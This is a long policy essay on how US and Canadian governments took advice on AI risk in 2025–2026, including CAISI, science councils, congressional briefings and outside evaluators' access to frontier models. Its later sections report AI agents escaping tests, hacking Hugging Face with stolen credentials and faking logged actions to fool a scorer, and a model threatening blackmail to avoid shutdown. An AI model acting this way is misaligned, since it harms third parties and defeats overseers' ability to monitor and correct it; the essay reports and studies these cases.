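The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, fared better. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd, because the institute tested models under voluntary agreements and had no power to regulate anyone.

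Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and did not mention loss of control among his examples. He also told it to guard American technology against unnecessary regulation by foreign governments, which is more a job for diplomats than for scientists. Its work otherwise continued, and FedScoop thought its main role looked more or less the same. By the summer of 2026, CyberScoop was describing it as a key government hub for assessing the dangers of frontier models.

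Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned after three months (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), and NIST's director has run the centre since.

In June 2026 the White House also ordered the centre to stop publishing evaluations of models, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The halt was not quite complete, since in November the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released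 in mid-June. The public can still read some of the centre's findings on Chinese models, but professors who study American models have lost a source of evaluations not written by the developers.

In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

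The critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI has also asked for it to be increased. Both groups could be right, because scientists with more access to the president may also find it harder to publish something he dislikes.

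### Two policies on scientific evidence

In a 2021 memorandum, Biden committed agencies to "evidence-based decisions guided by the best available science and data". Trump withdrew it in his first days back in office, through an executive order mainly about energy. On 23 May 2025 he signed another order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which directs agencies to use science that is reproducible, open about uncertainty, reviewed without bias and "without conflicts of interest". Tran and colleagues observe that both presidents accepted that evidence should be the foundation of policy.

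The order made three changes that could affect advice on AI:

1. Agencies had to return to the scientific-integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office, until they wrote new ones. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) says the policies they gave up had aimed to reduce political interference in research.
2. A political appointee in each agency now oversees complaints that staff have broken the rules, and can have scientific information corrected.
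3. Agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent.

The third change could matter most to people who warn of catastrophic risk. Nobody can use past cases to calculate the odds of losing control of AI, so an official who disliked a warning could call it overly precautionary. But the exception for pertinent scenarios is wide, and the White House still asked PCAST to examine model control.

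The order has also done little to make AI testing more open. It directs agencies to publish the data and analysis behind important policies, but it exempts national security and lets agency heads decide how much of the order applies to national-security work. The centre's evaluations of cyberattacks and weapons easily count as such work.

Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calls the order a "smoke screen" for a political agenda in *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics* (2025). But the order also includes some safeguards. For example, agencies' new policies should allow for dissenting views and protect employees from efforts to deter alternative scientific opinions. How well these safeguards work depends on the appointees who apply them. The order governs how agencies use science and doesn't limit the president's choice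 of his own advisers.

### Was the earlier advice one-sided?

The administration says that it is correcting a bias. Trump's order blames Biden's officials for politicising science, partly by encouraging agencies to consider diversity in planning and communicating it. It gives three examples of misleading advice:

- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic that included edits by a teachers' union.
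- The National Marine Fisheries Service used a worst-case projection for right whales that it thought was very likely wrong, and a court overturned the result.
- Several agencies used an extreme scenario for climate change, which assumes that people will burn more coal than estimates say they can recover.

These complaints are reasonable, and the second resembles one that Narayanan and Kapoor make about estimates of AI risk. But none of the three concerns AI. The administration's supporters can say with some justice that Biden's science council leaned towards universities, since only nine of its members came from industry or government.

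Their case is weaker on AI policy. Under Biden, a Google executive was vice-chair of the committee on AI, the White House negotiated safety commitments directly with seven companies, and NTIA declined to restrict open-weight models. Replacing nineteen academics with one also goes far beyond restoring balance.

The administration's simpler argument for its appointments is that it wants a different kind of advice. Kratsios said the new council would focus on what technology means for American workers and how the country can keep its lead. Executives know a good deal about both, but they are less obviously suited to judging whether their own products are dangerous. In March 2026 the White House was not yet asking them to do that.

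### Where outsiders still had a hearing

Congress continued to invite outside experts. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) describes four hearings on AI in September 2025, with witnesses from the University of Texas, the Stimson Center, the R Street Institute and the Brookings Institution. At one of them, a House subcommittee considered whether federal law should override state laws on AI. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at Texas, argued that California's rules for training models would in effect bind the whole country, and Adam Thierer of R Street wanted Congress to start with overriding state rules on frontier models. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, called broad federal preemption of state laws "reckless", according to StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*.

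These witnesses show that people didn't need to work for a developer to testify. But most were specialists in law or policy, and they argued mainly about which level of government should regulate AI. Bengio and Russell, by contrast, spent much of their 2023 Senate testimony explaining what the technology might do.

State governments were the more important alternative. California's working group finished its report five months after Trump took office, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The federal government could still limit how states use such advice. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July 2025 the White House recommended withholding federal money from states whose AI rules it considered burdensome.

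Anyone can also still answer a federal agency's request for comments. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related federal proposals and inquiries. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. Professors are supplying agencies with evidence, but a comment is a poor substitute for a seat on a council because nobody has to discuss it with its author.

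After January 2025, outside scientists lost access to the White House and the bodies that advise it, but lost much less access to Congress and the states. The loss matters because presidents had made most federal policy on frontier AI through executive orders and voluntary agreements, while Congress passed no law on it.

### Canada's council

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, named a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026, two days before Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force. Riehl (2026), in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, lists its thirteen members:

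| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Research | Yoshua Bengio; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University; Valérie Pisano, head of the research institute Mila |
| Technology and investment | Sanja Fidler, who formerly led an Nvidia laboratory; Michelle Zatlyn of Cloudflare; Ajay Agrawal and Jordan Jacobs, co-founders of investment firms; John Graham, head of the national pension fund's investment arm |
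| Other business | Eric Lamarre, a McKinsey adviser; Louis Vachon, formerly of National Bank |
| Government | Patrick Pichette, a former investor who runs a new federal digital agency; Senator Thomas Pitfield; Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser |

Only Bengio and Hadfield are in the Canadian group mainly as independent researchers, although Agrawal and Fidler have also been professors. The group therefore differs less from PCAST than it first appears to. But Bengio and Hadfield both work on the risks of AI, whereas PCAST's one academic works on quantum physics. The United States declined to back Bengio's international report, and he now advises the Canadian government.

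Carney will take an "active role" in setting the council's agenda, according to *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (Karadeglija, 2026). That gives its members better access to him than most advisers have, but it also lets him decide what they discuss. Canada also has other AI councils, including one for labour, one for culture and an older one that gives the innovation minister more technical advice.

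Some people in Canada's technology industry think that Bengio and Hinton already have too much influence. Patriquin (2025), in *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, interviewed Nicole Janssen, who co-founded the AI consultancy AltaML and sat with Bengio on an earlier advisory council. She argued that frightening talk about AI, mostly from the two scientists, had left Canadians knowing less about it and using it less. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, valued their commitment but worried that they left too little room for people with other concerns.

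Patriquin cites a 2025 KPMG survey that ranked Canada behind all but a handful of countries in AI training and literacy, but this is weak evidence against the scientists. Bengio and Hinton addressed their warnings to the whole world, and European leaders repeated one of them in speeches, so the warnings can't easily explain why Canada in particular lagged. Patriquin's point about exaggeration is stronger. He heard Bengio say in April 2023 that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years, which did not happen. Missing such a short deadline makes a scientist's next warning easier to dismiss.

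Bengio replied that scientists have a duty to warn the public about significant risks, and that safe AI is also trustworthy and reliable AI, which the industry needs in order to grow. Less than ten months later, Carney appointed him, but not Janssen, to the new council. However, the national strategy the council will advise on aims to speed up AI adoption and build Canadian AI companies, much as Bengio's critics wanted.

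## September 2026: the same warning from scientists and from company chiefs

By the summer of 2026, few outside scientists sat on the bodies that advise the White House, though members of Congress could still invite them. In September, Hinton and the heads of the largest AI companies gave politicians much the same warning within days of each other. This is the closest thing to a natural comparison between the two groups, but it is imperfect because their audiences differed. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted to pause AI development, invited the scientists, while President Trump, who did not want a pause, signed an agreement with the executives.

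The warnings came after AI agents escaped from tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

### The companies' staff, then a chief executive

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. They worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people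 can understand or control them.

The Future of Life Institute had wanted an immediate pause in 2023, whereas the employees wanted the ability to pause later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan they did not want a pause. Altman also said he supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

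Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. This is a problem for the seat-at-the-table argument, which holds that a careful company near the front pulls its rivals along. More than 1,200 people who already had a seat at the table said they needed a government's help.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that preventing risks was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone far beyond their task. He thought more capable agents that behaved the same way could, within six to twelve months, set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds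 of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought slowing down might give safety researchers an extra year or two.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take the first step alone and promised to do so. He acknowledged that some forms of the second step were legally difficult and needed government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

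Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon supported the proposal, and Altman also promised to admit evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Members of Congress responded to the essay the day it appeared, a Saturday. Representative Ro Khanna, whose words gave the Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) its title, wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers. Representative Ted Lieu thanked Amodei, then asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. Few professors could get members of Congress to respond to an essay so quickly. But Khanna and Lieu treated Amodei more as someone to question than as an adviser, and both wanted more than he had offered.

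Trump responded on the Monday. He repeatedly called the fear that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and compared it to warnings about climate change, as Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons* reports. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. In China, the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto.

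### An hour at the Capitol

Sanders had already planned a briefing for 16 September. In a letter to other senators, he promised "some of the leading experts in the world" and pointed to a post by Jacob Coxon (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had just quit because he thought neither company took the dangers seriously.

The speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). At Schumer's first forum three years earlier, about half the guests were current or former technology executives.

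Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came, according to an NBC News report relayed by HuffPost Greece (2026). The speakers were not under oath, and the briefing left no public record. While readers can compare what Altman and Marcus told the Senate in 2023 with what senators did next, the evidence for this briefing is what people said as they left.

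Hinton told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down". He thought lawmakers had perhaps a year left to act and "not much more", according to NDTV Profit (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". Because his deadline is for passing laws, a 2027 without a catastrophe would not prove him wrong. It might still damage his credibility, as Bengio's two-year warning in 2023 damaged Bengio's with some Canadians.

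Hinton also proposed that Congress require developers to build shutdown mechanisms into advanced models. A bill from Kennedy would have made AI companies develop a way to shut down agents at a moment's notice if they got out of control, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Kennedy conceded that the bill was imperfect but thought that lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts". Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it on the day of the briefing (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*) because he was worried about innovation.

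The briefing can't have inspired the bill, since Kennedy must have written the bill beforehand. Russell, an outside expert, may have inspired it less directly, since he had asked the Senate for a kill switch in 2023. By 2026 the idea had been around Congress too long to be credited to any one person.

After the briefing, Lieu said that the summer's events sounded like science fiction but had really happened, and that people should control AI, not the other way round. Sanders thought his colleagues felt a growing urgency, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, but as the host he had reason to say so. Paul's objection is better evidence of what the Senate was prepared to do that week, and the House was about to leave for the midterm elections.

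### The executives' rooms

A week later, on 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chiefs urged the UN to act. A briefing does not commit the council to anything, and a year earlier Kratsios had told the council that the United States totally rejected international control of AI. The two executives were asking for more international cooperation than their government had been willing to consider.

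On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Blumenthal said the next day that companies could simply stop being "morally bound". Blumenthal had said much the same about the commitments that Biden obtained from seven companies in 2023.

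| Occasion | Who took part | What officials agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, 28 July | More than 1,200 company staff, including executives | Nothing |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Amodei, with later support from other company chiefs | Nothing; Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators |
| Capitol briefing, 16 September | Hinton, Tegmark, Cotra and members of Congress | Nothing |
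| Security Council briefing, 23 September | Altman, Amodei and the council's member states | Nothing binding |
| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary controls and outside audits |

Trump signed the accord 15 days after he called the fears a hoax, and no outside scientist signed it with him. The executives' proposals probably shaped the text, since its outside auditors resemble the evaluators Amodei proposed. But the accord omits the main request in Amodei's essay, a limit on the pace of progress. Trump may have chosen the easiest item on the executives' list because it let him respond to public alarm without supporting a law. He might have been less willing to choose from a list written by professors, though nobody offered him one that month.

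### Twenty-two authors

On 28 September, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and senior researchers at AI companies, published a paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they reported tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by the middle of 2028, carry out research projects that take people months. This is the development that worried Hinton, Amodei and the employees, because faster research would also speed up the improvement of AI.

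Because company researchers and outside scientists wrote the paper together, it is harder to tell whose advice an official is following when she acts on it, and harder to dismiss that advice as the view of one side. Company researchers can contribute what they have seen of unreleased models. Hinton and Bengio, who don't work for a company that the argument might affect, can vouch for it.

Scientists and executives had also signed the extinction statement together in 2023, but that was a single sentence. Writing a paper together took closer cooperation, because coauthors have to agree on evidence and wording. If company researchers wanted outsiders' names on their argument, they probably doubted that taking part in policy discussions was enough to make people believe them. The outsiders may equally have needed the companies' knowledge, and the author list doesn't show which group needed the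 other more.

### From October to December

Before the month ended, the two parties in Congress were further apart in their stated positions than the scientists and executives were. Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but members also disagreed within each party, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026).

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the strictest rules. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they unveiled their bill on 23 September, the day of the Security Council briefing. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department of AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government had written safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international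 agreements against superintelligence.

Much of this matches what the Future of Life Institute had requested in its 2023 pause letter and its 2025 superintelligence statement. Sanders and Casar went further in one respect, because their ban would be permanent and the institute's was conditional. The older letters may explain the similarity. Tegmark's briefing probably does not, since Sanders had been promoting a pause since at least August. The bill had little chance of passing, but it was the first Senate bill with a prominent sponsor to include the demand that developers had ignored in 2023.

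An outside expert, METR president Chris Painter, testified publicly on 30 September at Hawley's subcommittee hearing, "Rogue AI". He told senators that agents now work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He wanted companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Several senators backed him. Hawley was more interested in making developers pay for the harm their products cause, which he and Blumenthal had proposed in 2023. According to Krishnan, the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

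In early October, Carney appointed Bengio to Canada's new council, while Trump's Super Intelligence Force sought advice from a science council made up mostly of executives and investors.

On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government also announced that the two countries would have a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei had all wanted governments to cooperate on the danger. Earlier in 2026, Sanders had held a panel on AI risk with Chinese scholars. One of them, Xue Lan, a specialist in science policy, told him that international efforts were so far "not enough and not very effective", according to the transcript in Pekingnology. But nothing public ties the dialogue to a particular adviser, and both governments have their own reasons to want a warning when an agent escapes, because companies in both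 countries build these systems.

In November the Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says these results and public worry about security and jobs made a safety law more likely. Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. By then he wanted Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

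UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test models, with a regulator able to stop a release. Bengio and Russell had asked the Senate for something similar in 2023. Amodei had agreed with part of it even then, but the companies' leaders had still moved further towards the scientists' position than the scientists had towards theirs.

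Congress had passed none of this by early December. The proposals closest to becoming law were three bills to tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips, and negotiators were trying to fit them into the annual defence bill. Amodei supported all three. On 1 December, House committee leaders questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia for nearly 12 hours, including about chips that had reached China and an alleged Chinese spy, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*.

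The next day, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech and promised to reintroduce his bill in January, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports. He said that health officials would shut a restaurant that made its customers sick, but Congress was letting companies build something that could kill everybody.

### What moved officials?

The summer's incidents best explain the timing. Hinton had been saying for more than three years that AI could escape human control. Fortune (2023) reported that he was already due to speak with Sanders and the White House in May 2023. If his warnings had been enough, Congress would probably have acted sooner. Sanders referred to the Hugging Face attack when he called the briefing, and Hawley's hearing was partly about it. Senator Chris Van Hollen cited OpenAI's repeated containment failures when he said its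 latest model should come off the market unless the company could guarantee the model's safety.

Amodei also cited the attack. If it changed his mind, some of the influence that executives appeared to have in September should be attributed to the incidents.

However, the incidents didn't persuade everyone. Trump called the danger a hoax two months after the attack. Some politicians were already worried. On 15 July, before Hugging Face disclosed what had happened, Ted Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI". His office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026) also quotes his complaint that House Republican leaders had not passed a single law with guardrails on AI that term.

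The outside scientists' warnings help explain who was ready to act and what they proposed, and Sanders is the best example. In November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face attack, he discussed AI with Hinton in front of a Georgetown University audience, according to McCourt School of Public Policy's *AI* (2025). He quoted Hinton and Bengio in his December speech, and his bill is much closer to outsiders' proposals than to Amodei's. But Sanders has distrusted large companies for decades, and might have wanted to restrain the AI companies even without the scientists' warnings.

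Sanders also used the executives' own statements. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his August letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, which demanded that they pause and quoted their own safety pledges. In December he cited Amodei, Altman, Brockman and Musk alongside the scientists, as Sunak had done with the extinction statement in 2023. Politicians who want to act on scientists' warnings seem to find it easier once the developers have agreed with those warnings.

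The executives' strongest claim to influence is the accord, because they had access to the president and what he signed resembled something they had offered to do anyway. They failed as completely as Hinton did to bring about a slowdown. A president who disagreed could ignore both company chiefs and scientists, even when they asked for much the same thing.

Voters may have had more effect on Congress than any of these people. Americans voted on 47 local measures about AI data centres in 2026 and approved only one that supported building them, according to UA.News. Many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction, but legislators who want to be re-elected have to consider their votes whatever the reason for them.

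## Judging frontier models without access to them

When Hinton briefed senators in September 2026, he had been out of Google for more than three years, and the most capable models were available only to their developers. People who build AI can fairly ask how he would know what those models do. They can ask the same of any professor, and outsiders find this part of the seat-at-the-table argument the hardest to answer. An article that Fortune (2026) published in August makes the milder point that most expertise on frontier safety is inside the companies, although it should not stay there.

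Critics who say outsiders cannot judge frontier models conflate seeing a model with building one. METR and Apollo Research have examined a good deal of unreleased work without training a frontier model themselves. How much an outsider needs to see depends on what they are claiming.

### What each kind of access can support

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access on a range from black-box, where a tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs, to white-box, where the tester can examine the model's internals. They complain that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

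A finer division shows roughly what each kind of access is good for:

| What the outsider has | What she can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That a failure happens | How often, and why |
| A programming interface (API) | How often it happens in controlled tests | What the model can do with its safeguards off |
| A version without safeguards | The most dangerous help the model can give | What goes on inside it |
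| The weights | How it works internally, and how easily someone can retrain it | Which part of its training caused a behaviour |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | How the company uses the model |
| Unreleased models and internal records | What the newest systems can do, and how well the company controls them | Whatever the company holds back |

Researchers don't always gain these levels of access in order. A professor can download an open-weight model and study its internals without seeing any of its training records.

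### Deception

Ordinary access is enough to show that models can deceive. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The test consisted of an invented story and some instructions, so a university could have run something similar through an API.

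It is harder to say what such tests prove. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that scientists at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated conclusions. They compared the field to the 1970s, when excited researchers read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language. Aengus Lynch, lead author of the blackmail study, said his team kept closing off the model's other options, for example by telling it that the chief executive was on a plane. He defended this as a way to show people what the risk looks like. The institute's criticism concerned test design and interpretation, and a careful reader could have made most of it without access to a model.

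Researchers with only public access therefore showed that models will deceive when somebody arranges the circumstances, but the evidence that they do it unprompted came from a company's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked actions so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description.

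OpenAI had not designed the exercise to provoke any of this behavior, which makes it better evidence than the blackmail story. But the faked actions the investigators found were small trials, and where the agents wrote down why they altered transcripts, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people.

Finding out where deception comes from takes still more access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can come to favour whatever a grader rewards over what users ask for, and that this tendency can increase during training. Nobody could have discovered the increase from the finished product, because that requires comparing copies of the model from different stages of training.

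### Cyberattacks

Claims about hacking are harder to check from outside, because public models have filters that block dangerous requests. Wijk and his colleagues ran into these filters even though they were only using a model to analyse the July attack, so OpenAI had to give them an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models.

The attack is also the strongest support for the charge against academics. Hugging Face could see from its own systems that it had an intruder, and it published a timeline. But about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. A professor who had tested every product OpenAI sold would not have tested the model that did most of the damage. She might have noticed some of the same tendencies in Sol, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the exercise, and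 Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Government scientists can see a model somewhat earlier than professors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic gave Britain's institute an early snapshot of a model, and Anthropic's outside testers work through an API that does not store what they type. This protects the testers' methods, but the company still chooses which model they study.

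### Loss of control

Russell told the Senate in 2023 why people might fail to keep power over more capable machines. His argument applies to any sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals, so he could make it without access to any company's models. Whether a particular company could lose control of its agents this year is a factual question, and most of the information needed to answer it is on that company's own computers.

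METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It divides the question into means, motive and opportunity. Outsiders can learn something about means and motive by testing public models, but opportunity depends on a company's own monitoring and security. To assess opportunity, METR used non-public information from four companies.

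Much of the worry about control is about how much AI is speeding up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to measure this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that guess very uncertain.

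The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models made that view untenable. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In this case, the companies knew something important that even well-informed outsiders did not, and the outsiders changed their minds when they saw it.

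The gap may widen. METR also tests public models without special access, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Ways in

Some outsiders get access through government institutes, as in Britain. Others need a contract with a developer, which can refuse them. Researchers who look for weaknesses without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. California's working group wanted legal protection for these researchers, but legislators left it out of SB 53.

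A few laws now require access or audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July, that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, supported the law. It argued in its founding paper that a credible audit depends on deep access to non-public information.

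The most ambitious arrangements followed Amodei's September pledge to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, which Altman promised to match. The results so far differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Risks, incidents and company practices | Reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
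| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Narrow | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Most internal systems | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Needs approval | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

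The details about Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which also reports that six METR employees work at Anthropic. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

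OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

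These rules matter because employees know where evaluators should look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni said his former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

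OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A year earlier, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that outside assessments protect against blind spots, which suggests the company believes outsiders can judge its models.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can do with good but incomplete access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, first visited OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

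The investigators pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for another four days in total. By the end they had:

- about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked;
- more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- enough computing capacity to search all this quickly.

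They also checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

These records let Wijk and colleagues explain why about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face could not have seen from its side. Many of the agents had a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had found them honestly, so they sought information from Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

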